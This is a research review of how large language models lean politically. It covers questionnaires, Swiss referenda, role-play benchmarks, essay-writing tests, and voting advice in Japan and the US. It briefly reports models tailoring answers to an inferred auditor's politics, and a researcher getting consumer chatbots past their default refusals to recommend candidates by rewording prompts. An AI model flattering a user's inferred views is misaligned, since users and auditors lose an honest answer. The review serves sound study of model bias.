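Suppose a model answers three questions yes, rather yes and no (100, 75 and 0), while a legislator answers rather yes, rather no and no (75, 25 and 0). The differences are 25, 50 and 0, and their squares are 625, 2,500 and 0, which average about 1,042. Dividing by 10,000 gives 0.104, and subtracting that from 1 gives an agreement of 89.6%.

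Leading models from 19 families agreed with one another 92.3% on average, compared with 88.6% for politicians within the same party. The score is lenient, because "rather yes" and "rather no" count as 75% agreement even though they are on opposite sides of a question. The 7.7 points of disagreement between models could come from flat contradictions on about 5 of the 67 questions or from mild ones on about 21. The typical gap between two answers to the same question was about 28 points for models and 34 for party colleagues, so rival models were only modestly closer to one another than members of the same party were.

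Models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. This is compatible with a map that places them nearest to two moderate parties, because the map shows only two dimensions of difference, while the agreement score uses every question.

### Forty-eight real ballots

Swiss citizens also vote on individual laws and constitutional amendments several times a year, and before each vote the government sends them an explanatory booklet. Barmettler took 48 federal votes held between March 2021 and March 2026 and asked nine leading models to vote yes or no. In the main version, each model read only the booklet's short summary, in German. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time, which left eight usable models. Swiss parties publish voting recommendations, and agreement here means the share of votes on which a model matched a party's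 recommendation.

The leftward pattern disappeared on the referenda. The correlation between how far right a party stood and how much a model agreed with it averaged −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referenda, where most models agreed most with the Centre and the Liberals, a centre-right party. The models favoured the Social Democrats over the Centre by 4 percentage points on the questionnaire, but favoured the Centre by 22 points on the referenda. All eight models shifted in the same direction, which would happen by chance about once in 128 tries (p = 0.008).

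A model's position on the questionnaire also did not predict whether its votes would favour the left or the right (the correlation was −0.25, far from significant). But with only eight models, a correlation had to reach about 0.74 to be significant, and a measure on which models barely differ is unlikely to predict anything.

The models also stopped resembling one another, as their rates of voting yes show:

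| Model | Yes, German | Yes, French | Yes, Italian | Yes, Romansh | Same answer in all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77.1% |
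| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50.0% |

In German, Grok approved 3 of the 48 proposals and Llama approved 31, so they disagreed on at least 28. A citizen who consulted both would have noticed the difference, even though rival models had looked almost the same on the questionnaire.

Grok and Mistral voted no on a large majority of both progressive and conservative proposals. Barmettler classified a yes vote as progressive on 23 proposals and conservative on 17. Grok rejected 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones, while Mistral rejected 78% and 88%, respectively.

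### Why the votes differ from the questionnaire

Barmettler's preferred explanation is that the models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when a specific bill brings costs and trade-offs. Left-wing parties recommend change more often than other parties do, so a model that rejects most proposals will agree with them less often without becoming more conservative. This explanation fits Grok and Mistral well, but not GPT-5.4 or Claude, which approved about half of the proposals.

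The contrast between principle and practice is also less clear-cut than the study's title implies. The Smartvote questionnaire includes a concrete policy, a minimum wage of 4,000 francs. Its questions also came with arguments on both sides, while the referendum summaries did not. Barmettler uses this difference to rule out the arguments as the cause of the shift, but it also means the models had less to weigh in the supposedly concrete test. When Grok received the full booklet with both sides' arguments, it approved 25% of the proposals it answered instead of 6%.

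Another possible explanation for the shift is that the models remembered the results. The votes took place between 2021 and 2026, and news reports of the results may have been in the models' training text. GPT-5.4 matched 47 of the 48 results and Claude 46. A model that recited every result would agree most with the parties most often on the winning side, and would look centrist if those were the parties of the centre. This contradicts Barmettler's argument that remembered results could not explain the shift because they do not determine which party a model agrees with.

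Barmettler tested whether the models had memorized the results by comparing votes held before and after each model's release, and found no significant drop in how often the models matched the results. The data were limited. Llama's match rate fell from 75% to 62.5%, but only eight votes came after its release.

The change of scale is a smaller problem. Replacing four answer options with two lowers the agreement figures, so Barmettler relies on which party ranks highest rather than on the size of the drop. Some of the eight models may have ended up in the centre because they rejected change, and others because they reproduced memorised results. In that case, their similar party profiles would not reflect a shared political outlook.

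### One ballot in four languages

The official booklets exist in German, French, Italian and Romansh, so Barmettler could ask every question in each language. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of votes, but Mistral did so on only half. Llama approved 65% of the proposals in German and 94% in Italian.

Mistral's rate of yes answers rose from 17% in German to 82% in Romansh. It refused 42% of the Romansh questions, but counting each refusal as a no would still leave the rate at about 48%, well above the German figure.

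The models do not seem to imitate the voters who speak each language. German-speaking and French-speaking Swiss often vote differently, but the gaps between the models' German and French answers did not match the gaps between the cantons that speak those languages. The test could easily have missed a modest link. For Llama and Mistral, at least, people who use the same chatbot in different languages may not get the same default answers.

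### Forced choices and loaded statements

Some critics think that multiple-choice tests partly create the opinions they record. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed 12 earlier papers that had given models the Political Compass test, 10 of which had instructed the model to choose one of the four answers. When they removed that instruction, both versions of GPT-4 gave no usable answers. Even the most compliant of the ten models they tested failed to choose an answer for about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of 100 unusable replies, 63% argued both sides, 22% argued one side and 6% were refusals.

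Small changes in wording also shifted the scores. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when asked how it "perceives" each statement, but −3.2 and −4.4 when asked to "state" its opinion. That gap is larger than the one the test's website showed between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Across ten such rewordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements. Yet both GPT-3.5 and Mistral, the other model in this experiment, stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant every time.

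Sakhawat and colleagues took their ten introductions from Röttger and colleagues but found that wording hardly mattered. Newer models may be less sensitive to it. Both results can also be true, because a shift of a point or two is a small share of the variation when the models' scores are far apart. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues support the critics in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*. In their experiments, phrasing significantly changed the scores, while the technical settings for generating text barely did.

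Rewording the statements has changed the direction of the lean less than its size. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* tested seven open models on 11 versions of every statement in 14 languages, and the larger models still came out further towards the libertarian left.

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, object to the Political Compass itself. Its makers have published little about how they developed and tested the statements, some of which are loaded or irrelevant, such as the one on whether astrology explains many things. Faulborn and colleagues therefore added questions from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades, and collected 88,110 answers from 11 models. They also had GPT-4 rewrite each statement from the opposite political side. Their score first measures a model's lean towards each side:

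lean towards a side = share of that side's statements the model agrees with − share it disagrees with

total score = (lean towards the right − lean towards the left) / 2

A model that agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20% has a left lean of 0.5. If it also agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%, its right lean is −0.3. Its total score is then (−0.3 − 0.5)/2, or −0.4, on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with every statement scores zero.

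With this measure, Faulborn and colleagues found that the Political Compass exaggerated the lean of some models, including GPT-3.5. Scores were often unstable, but models with instruction training still leaned left. In *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025) tested eight models on the Political Compass statements, using a version of the formula that ignores neutral answers. All eight scored as left-wing and libertarian, with economic scores between −0.57 and −0.92. Those scores may overstate the lean, since leaving out neutral answers pushes any score away from zero.

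*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) accepts that the methods have shortcomings but argues that so many studies reporting the same lean must be detecting something real. The argument has some force, but it depends on how independent the studies are. Papers that all use the Political Compass are like Dietrich and List's jurors, who all read the same body of evidence, and adding more such papers cannot correct a flaw in the test. Faulborn's survey questions and Barmettler's Smartvote results therefore add more to the case than another Political Compass study would.

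Even several good questionnaires could share a flaw if models adapt their answers to whoever they infer is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* tested this on six leading models with the Political Compass and two sets of Pew Research Center questions, one with 1,540 items. With no information about the asker, all six leaned left on all three questionnaires. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the models' answers to the same questions shifted strongly.

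### What a weak model's score is worth

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (September 2026) measured how much of a Political Compass score comes from the test conditions. It tested eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 series, each with 300 combinations of language, wording, answer order and other details. Changing the language typically moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

The order of the answers alone can make a model appear to have a political position. A model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores zero on economics but 4.4 points towards the authoritarian end of the social axis. The study therefore also presented the answers in reverse order to cancel out such habits.

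It then went beyond the final score and measured the share of a model's answers that pointed left on economic statements or in a libertarian direction on social ones. A model that ignored the content would score 50%. The smallest Gemma model scored 50% on both axes, even when instructed to adopt a particular ideology. As the study had predicted, its near-central score did not indicate moderation. A survey that includes many such models will make the market look more diverse than it is for people who use the leading chatbots.

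The largest Gemma model reached 71% on economic statements and 70% on social ones. That is a real lean, but about 5 of its 18 economic answers still pointed right. Instructions to answer as a centrist made its answers milder but didn't move them far towards the centre. Its strong answers on economics fell from 61% to 21%, but 64% of its answers still pointed left.

These results also bear on Barmettler's study, which used one wording and settings that always return the most probable answer. *Navigating the digital spectrum* found that such settings hide a model's uncertainty, which then shows up as greater sensitivity to small changes in the prompt, especially in the Qwen models.

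### Are newer models further left?

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi avoided forced choices by having 27 models write a short essay on each Political Compass statement. GPT-3.5 Turbo then rated each essay's stance, and its ratings matched human judgements about 90% of the time. By default, 20 of the 27 models fell in the libertarian-left quadrant, a smaller share than Sakhawat and colleagues found. Economic scores ranged from −6.9 to +1.4, a wide range for models said to share a position.

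They were mainly interested in the Overton window, the range of ideas that a society considers acceptable. They told each model to write essays from extreme positions around the map and measured how much of it the essays covered. Gemini 2.0 Flash's essays covered 67.5% of the map and DeepSeek-R1's covered 1.3%, so rival models differ greatly in the views they will express on request.

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi also remark that later models from most developers lean further left. They did not test this, and the economic scores they published support it for only one of the three largest series:

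| Developer | Economic scores, from older to newer models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo −3.0, GPT-4 −0.6, GPT-4 Turbo −0.7, GPT-4o −0.4, GPT-5 mini −6.2 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro −6.6, Gemini 1.5 Pro −1.9, Gemini 2.0 Flash −5.1 |
| Meta | Llama 2 −2.0, Llama 3 −4.6, Llama 4 −6.4 |

A steady drift to the left remains unproven, and only Meta's models show one. OpenAI's apparent jump comes from one small model that ran with different settings from the rest. Claude 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have identical published scores on both axes, even though one covered 0.3% of the map and the other 51.4%, which suggests a copying error. Barmettler's comparison of 12 pairs, which split evenly, is a fairer test but too small to settle the question.

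### From test scores to conversations

Questionnaires are best for comparing models with one another. Every model responds to the same statements, so a badly placed midpoint doesn't change the distances between their scores. But a shared format can also make models look more alike than they are. With only four permitted answers, models have little room to differ, and a shared tendency to agree with statements would make their scores even more similar. This may have happened in Barmettler's study, where models that scored close together on the questionnaire were spread apart on the referenda.

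We can infer much less from a model's questionnaire score about what its users read. Users rarely ask a chatbot to rate statements on a four-point scale, and when Röttger and colleagues stopped forcing models to choose an answer, many presented both sides. Questionnaire scores may not even predict how models handle other political tasks. Sakhawat and colleagues had their 26 models label the political slant of 1,063 news articles, and the models' economic scores explained only 0.4% of the variation in their errors on economic news.

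## Open-ended answers and voting advice

People who ask a chatbot about politics usually get prose, so several research teams have studied free-text answers instead of multiple-choice ones. Free text can't be scored with an answer key. A member of the public, a researcher or another language model has to judge which way each answer leans, and the result can depend on which of them does it.

### Letting the public judge

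Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge the slant of paired answers on 30 political topics. Each respondent made about 18 judgments. They defined a model's slant on a topic as the balance of respondents' opinions, without a test formula or expert coding.

Readers saw a significant leftward slant in nearly all of the 24 models, and they rated one widely used model as left-leaning on 24 of the 30 topics. Many Democrats judged the answers to be left-leaning, even though the answers were presumably closer to their own views. This makes the result stronger than if it rested on Republicans alone, who might see bias in any answer they disagree with.

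The researchers then told the models to adopt a neutral stance. On average, readers perceived less slant in the new answers and were more interested in using the model again. The instruction seems to work by making the models use more ambivalent wording. In an example from Stanford's business school, where Hall works, one model's default answer favoured abolishing the death penalty and left out victims' families and the question of deterrence. A Google model with the neutral instruction gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

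Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also found that language models are poor at predicting whether people will see another model's answer as slanted. This is a problem for most other studies of free text, which save money by using a language model in place of human readers.

### Phrases, policy advice and role play

In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado combined four measures, so that the result would not depend on the flaws of any one:

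- **Vocabulary:** how often a model uses phrases typical of Democrats in Congress, such as "gun violence", and phrases typical of Republicans, such as "balanced budgets", with 1,000 phrases for each party.
- **Policy advice:** whether GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, labels the model's policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning.
- **Sentiment:** how positively the model writes about 290 politicians, judges and journalists, again according to GPT-4o mini.
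- **Tests:** the average result on three online political questionnaires, each taken ten times.

The conversational models leaned left on all four measures. The vocabulary measure does not rely on an AI to judge the text, and Rozado checked it on a million articles from 48 news outlets. The results correlated at 0.80 with the bias ratings of AllSides, a company that classifies news media. It is less certain which score counts as neutral. Even a model deliberately trained on right-wing material used Republican phrases only slightly more than Democratic ones. A possible reason, Rozado suggests, is that Democratic phrases like "health insurance" are more common in everyday English. If so, a neutral text would score as mildly Democratic.

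To rank 20 models, Rozado converted each measure to a common scale and averaged the four:

standardised score = (model's score − average of all models) / standard deviation of all models

A standardised score shows a model's political position only relative to its rivals. If the average on some test is −3 and the standard deviation is 2, a model that scores −1 gets a standardised score of +1, although it is still left of centre. The least slanted model was Gemma 1.1 2b, a small Google model, followed by an early version of Grok. The two most slanted were Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, also from Google. So in this older generation, switching between one company's models could change the slant more than switching companies.

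*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) uses role play to push models beyond polite neutrality. Each of its 20 scenarios puts the model in a dispute, such as one over a city's decision to shelter undocumented immigrants. Over four stages, the model describes its reaction, weighs conflicting loyalties, says what it will not compromise on as a deadline approaches, and explains what it sacrificed. Three judge models, versions of Grok, GPT and Claude, score the replies on ten traits, such as egalitarianism and respect for tradition. The overall scale runs from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

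Seven of the eight models scored between 25 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this average is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Another passage of the paper gives Grok's score as −22.7. The pressure made the models commit more firmly, from 3.1 to 4.5 on a five-point scale, but hardly changed their political positions. No model shifted by more than 8.5 points between the first stage and the last.

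The zero point is again doubtful. Khetan and Khetan had the judges score a deliberately balanced answer, which received +15.5. Measured from that score, the seven left-leaning models are only 9 to 23 points to the left, and Grok is 23 points to the right. A single control answer is weak evidence for moving the centre, but it shows how much a verdict of "left" or "right" can depend on the judge. The distances between models are more reliable, since any constant error by the judges affects every model equally.

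### The Washington Post test and its rerun

The Washington Post's June 2026 test used a simpler criterion. Reporters recorded whether each short answer gave arguments from the left, the right or both. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments ranged from 80% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Decoder reports shares of 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Gab's Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3.

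On this measure, rival chatbots are far apart, but the gap depends heavily on the test's conditions. The rerun in the LessWrong reply, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, relaxed them one by one for two of the models:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left side only | Claude Opus 4.8, left side only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
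| Without any of the style instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The style instructions included a request not to title "the essay". The author suspects that the word "essay" led the models to argue for one side, though the differences were within the margin of error.

The fringe questions were those on which few Republicans hold the view the Post counted as right-leaning. One asked whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour, so its reputation for balance rests partly on an argument most conservatives would not make.

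An answer can mention both sides and still favour one, so the author had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, rescore the answers to the mainstream questions for overall leaning. They rated 67% of GPT-5.5's answers as left of centre, most of them moderately so, and 16% of Claude's. The two chatbots differed by 52 percentage points in how often they leaned left, compared with 16 points in how often they left out the right-wing case. Better test conditions reduced GPT-5.5's apparent slant, but it still leaned left far more often than Claude.

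These newer scores come from AI judges, which may not rate slant as people do. GPT-5.6 Sol matched 178 of the Post's 180 labels, but those labels marked whether an argument was present, which is easier to judge than which side an answer favours.

### Swedish essays, speeches and posts

Bruinsma and colleagues tested six models on 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, letters and social media captions, from a collection based on real user requests. They combined each task with each of their 107 policy proposals and framed each request in three ways, which produced 148,302 texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored each text from +2 (only arguments in favour) to −2 (only arguments against). A model's position on a proposal is its average score on neutral requests, which did not tell it to argue for or against.

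In response to the neutral requests about introducing a third legal gender, for example, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts entirely in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against. Its position is (22 + 1 + 0 − 17 − 40)/74, or −0.46. The other five models averaged +0.83.

Grok also took the more conservative position on migration and crime. It scored +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the others averaged −0.03. It was also more supportive than the others of banning burqas in public and of life sentences for teenagers. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), team member Moa Johansson links this to Elon Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views.

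The other models' place in the middle of Swedish politics can come from balanced texts or from one-sided texts that do not match any one party's programme. The parties' positions are +1, +2, −1 or −2, never zero, so a model that wrote perfectly balanced texts on everything would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. The actual distances ranged from 1.45 to 1.92. ChatGPT's model was in the middle mostly because of balance, since on 77 of the 107 proposals most of its texts were balanced. DeepSeek's texts were mostly one-sided on 38 proposals and Grok's on 50, always in favour, so their positions are far from neutral on individual issues.

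The requests that the researchers call neutral may also have encouraged agreement. One example is a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already assumes a side. No model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals without being asked to. On average, the five models other than Grok supported a third legal gender, but they also supported repealing the country's gender recognition law by almost as much (+0.79). The models share a habit of writing in favour of whatever the user brings up, but this habit has no fixed political direction.

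Bruinsma and colleagues contrast their result with a similar American test, in which every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that political context explains the difference, since Sweden is generally to the left of the United States on issues like taxation and welfare.

### Why Grok keeps changing places

Grok has come out on the left, on the right and in between. Much of the disagreement disappears if we compare it with its rivals rather than with zero:

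| Test | Grok's own position | Grok among its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Rozado | Moderately left | Second least left-leaning of 20 |
| Khetan and Khetan | Slightly right, but not significantly | Furthest right of 8 |
| The Washington Post | More left-only than right-only answers | Most right-only answers of 6 |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | As close to the centre-right Moderates as to the Social Democrats | Furthest right of 6 on several migration, crime and gender issues |

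In each of these tests, Grok is at or near the right-hand end of a group that mostly leans left. Whether that makes it right-wing depends on where the researchers put the centre.

The choice of topics also matters more for Grok than for other models. In *PoliticsBench*, its scores varied almost four times as much between scenarios as GPT's. The Post and the Chalmers team both tested Grok 4.3, so an update cannot explain why the Post found it mainly on the left and the Chalmers team found it conservative. Their results agree on gender. In the Post's test, Grok gave only right-leaning arguments about transgender rights, which The Decoder notes is also Musk's position. A test with many questions about taxes and health care will place Grok further left than one with many about gender and migration.

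Of the seven chatbots Brookings tested, only Grok had moved noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. Answers also vary with the format of the task. For example, Grok rejected nearly all the Swiss referendum proposals, both progressive and conservative.

### Japan: many routes to one party

Voting advice leaves less room for balance than an essay does, because it has to name a party or candidate. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) sent 36,300 requests from invented voters to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. They did this in the last week of the unusually rushed campaign for Japan's February 2026 general election. Each request gave the voter's gender, region and type of area, and most also stated an opinion on one of 12 issues. The model had to search the web and recommend one of 11 parties for the part of the election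 in which people vote for a party instead of a candidate.

When the voter stated no opinion, the models did not share a leftward lean. Three of them recommended the governing conservative party, the Liberal Democrats, in 41% to 50% of cases. GPT-5 Mini refused to choose in 55% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused in 66%. The Communist Party's share ranged from zero to 7%.

A single left-wing opinion could change the recommendation almost completely. The table shows how many percentage points this added to the probability that a model would recommend the Communists. The two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast differ only in whether they also searched posts on X.

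| Voter's opinion | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok | Grok with X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the pacifist constitution | +54 | +66 | +37 | +97 | +98 |
| Ban corporate donations | +34 | +85 | +88 | +98 | +100 |
| Be cautious about an espionage law | +57 | +67 | +85 | +91 | +92 |
| Cooperate more with China | under +1 | +60 | +42 | 0 | +1 |
| Cut the consumption tax on food | +5 | −7 | +6 | −2 | 0 |

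Gender, region and type of area mattered far less. For instance, the chatbots recommended the Liberal Democrats to women at most 7 percentage points less often than to men.

At least one other party, most often the small Social Democratic Party, shared each of the Communist Party's left-wing positions. The Communists told a newspaper survey that they were neither for nor against closer ties with China, while the Social Democrats were clearly in favour. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini still recommended the Communists to many voters who wanted cooperation with China. The agreement also has limits, since support for a lower consumption tax moved hardly anyone towards the Communists.

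Refusals also varied with voters' politics. GPT-5 Mini declined to advise 21% of voters with right-wing opinions, 16% of those with left-wing opinions, and 38% of those who wanted fewer foreign workers.

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pull towards the Communists to the party's open website. All the models could search it, but major Japanese newspapers block the programs that AI companies use to collect pages. The models often classified the party's material as independent news. That label is arguably not a mistake for the site of the party's newspaper, Akahata, which looks and reads like any other newspaper.

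If live search were the common cause, turning it off should remove the pattern. Miyazaki and Hall tested this after the election. Without search, the effect was much weaker in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but as strong or slightly stronger in GPT-4o Mini and Grok. Among newer and larger models, left-wing opinions raised the Communist share by 56 points with search and 60 without it for GPT-5.4, and by 43 points with search and 42 without it for Claude Opus 4.6.

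The sources the models cited also fit the explanation poorly. Party websites were the main source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers. The version of Grok without X cited mainly national newspapers in 48% of its answers, yet it usually steered left-wing voters to the Communists more strongly. Search therefore explains at most part of the effect, and only in some models. The open website could still be a common cause if its pages entered the models' training text. The models might also have learned from many sources that the Communists are Japan's best-known left-wing party, which would produce the same recommendations.

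Searching X moved Grok's recommendations modestly to the left, mostly from the two leading parties to smaller ones. Americans might expect Musk's platform to move them to the right, but in Japan candidates from across the political spectrum use it.

### The United States: two models, two parties

Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, found the reverse of agreement before the American midterm elections of 2026. On 21 October it asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races, three times each. The request named only the race, demanded a single candidate and told the model not to hedge. The models could search the web. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, calculated the results from Convovo's published data:

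| Answers | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Other candidates | 13 | 24 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

The headline figures, 97% Democrats for GPT and 92% Republicans for Grok, leave out refusals and other candidates. When these are included, the shares fall to 75% and 66%.

GPT and Grok agreed in fewer than one race in ten. Two models that picked their preferred party as often as these did, without considering the candidates, would agree about 10% of the time by chance. Local politics made only some difference. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

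The models also used different sources. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of Grok's answers, and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) reports that GPT relied on Wikipedia and on news organisations that have content agreements with OpenAI. Spektrum, a German science magazine, traces the slant to this choice of sources and topics. But the models wrote their own search queries, so the difference in sources may be a result of their leanings as well as a cause. Parikh argues that the choice of what to look up reflects implicit values.

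Grok's search results could explain its Republican picks, but turning off search did not show which way it would lean without them, because it mostly stopped answering. In a pilot with 30 races, it declined 27 times, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). Convovo then repeated all 479 races without search, listing the candidates and their parties in the prompt. Grok refused all three times in 441 races, and GPT did so in 43. Because this version also added the list of candidates, the lack of search may not be the only reason for the refusals.

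Convovo gave neither model standing instructions, but each request to Grok contained about 1,240 extra tokens (the word fragments that models process) that the researchers could not read or remove. These may also have influenced Grok's answers. The test therefore measured Grok together with whatever its developer had added.

Convovo reached both models through an API, the connection programmers use to build a model into their own products. The consumer apps of ChatGPT and Grok declined to answer the same question. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) quotes OpenAI's main objection, which was that an API request demanding a recommendation does not reflect what ChatGPT users experience. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT is designed to be objective by default. Grok's developer, now called SpaceXAI, did not comment in time.

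OpenAI's objection limits the result, since most people use the app. But Parikh later got the apps to answer with simple changes to the prompt, and their recommendations largely matched the API results. A refusal in the app therefore does not mean the model behind it has no lean. Parikh expects the lean to show in answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election, but Convovo has not yet shown that it does.

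### Agreement on issues, disagreement on candidates

By a rough count from the Swedish data, the market contains about 1.2 independent voices. Across the 107 proposals, the positions of any two of the six models correlated at 0.77 on average, so the formula for the effective number of voices gives 6/(1 + 5 × 0.77), or about 1.2. Without Grok, the most distinctive of the six, the average correlation is 0.85 and the count falls only slightly, to 1.1.

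This count assumes that the models have equal numbers of users and vary equally from issue to issue. It also leaves out how one-sided the texts are, which can differ greatly between two chatbots that favour the same proposals. ChatGPT's model and Grok were further apart than any other pair, mainly because one usually gave both sides and the other often gave only one.

The midterm test shows how a moderate difference on issues can become a complete split when models pick candidates. A voter can agree with a party on 55% of issues and still vote for it every time, and a model forced to choose could do the same. The effect on a population then depends on how many people use each model. If equal numbers of people took advice from the two models and both always picked a major-party candidate, 53% of the recommendations would go to Democrats and the two slants would almost cancel. If nine in ten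 people used GPT, 88% would go to Democrats.

Grok is not always the exception. In Japan, once a voter expressed a left-wing opinion on the constitution or corporate donations, Grok joined its rivals in recommending the Communists, and did so more often than any of them. These were not default positions as defined here, because the voter had revealed a view. When the voter revealed none, the models split between recommending the Liberal Democrats and refusing to answer. Models can therefore influence a given type of user in the same way even when their defaults differ. In the Japanese case, this would concentrate left-wing votes in one party without necessarily moving anyone to the left.

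These tests suggest that leading models other than Grok tend to favour similar policies when they write about them, but differ in how often they give the other side, so changing vendor does make a difference. When asked directly to recommend a candidate, both consumer apps that Convovo tried refused by default.

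## Models from different countries and the WEIRD lean

People who distrust American technology companies can use DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen instead. If these Chinese models have much the same default positions as ChatGPT and Claude, switching would hardly change the influence on a user. The models look alike on most domestic policy questions. They differ much more on China's government and its critics, where their answers also depend heavily on the language of the question.

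### Comparing a model with whole countries

To find out whose values a model's answers resemble, researchers give it a survey that people in many countries have already completed, then compare its answers with each country's averages. They often use the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, family, trust and politics.

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) compared one of OpenAI's GPT models of the time with 94,278 people in 65 nations. They asked the model each question 1,000 times, to match the size of a typical national sample, and kept 262 variables. They then correlated the model's average answers with each nation's. A high correlation means the model and the nation's people tended to give high or low answers to the same questions.

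The model resembled nations less the more culturally distant they were from the United States, according to a separate measure available for 49 nations. The correlation was −0.70, so distance from the United States accounts for about half of the variation in resemblance. The model was closest to the United States and Uruguay, while Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the furthest away. On two of the main dimensions along which nations differ, however, the model was an outlier among human populations.

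Other researchers place models on a cultural map devised by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from concern with economic and physical security to self-expression, which includes support for equality and environmental protection. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) rebuilds the map from 88 countries' answers to ten survey questions. Principal component analysis reduces the ten answers to two numbers, which a formula then rescales to fit the published map:

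horizontal position = 1.81 × first component + 0.38

vertical position = 1.61 × second component − 0.01

A model's answers go through the same steps, so the model gets a position as if it were a country. With only ten questions, one unusual answer can shift that position noticeably.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) found in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* that five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, all gave answers resembling those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When they told the models to answer as someone from a particular country, the later models moved closer to the real answers for 71% to 81% of countries. The WEIRD lean is therefore partly a default that users can change if they think to specify a country.

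### Do Chinese models give Chinese answers?

Some Chinese models answer surveys like these much as Americans do. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) tested two versions of DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-5 with a questionnaire by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, which compares national cultures on dimensions such as how readily people accept unequal power. All three models gave answers close to the American ones. None matched the Chinese answers, even when the researchers wrote in Chinese or told the model to reflect Chinese culture. The older GPT-4, prompted in English, was closer to China than to the United States, so a developer's nationality was a poor guide to its model's answers.

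*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared Chinese and American models on the World Values Survey and a questionnaire about moral judgements, and likewise concluded that American values persist in Chinese models. But Chinese models also differ from one another. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), Qwen matched Chinese values on all of Hofstede's dimensions, while DeepSeek showed about as little acceptance of unequal power as the American models. The study suggests that DeepSeek's developers may have had more international users in mind.

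On American party politics, too, a model's origin predicts little. For highly polarised topics such as abortion and immigration, Peng and colleagues gave each of 41 models a score from −1 (consistently Republican) to +1 (consistently Democratic):

score = (Democratic answers − Republican answers)/all answers × (1 − entropy/log₂3)

Entropy measures how evenly a model's answers are spread across Democratic, Republican and neutral. A model with eight Democratic answers and two neutral ones has a direction of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.72, which gives a score of 0.44. The formula moves inconsistent models' scores towards zero, so a score near zero may mean neutrality or inconsistency.

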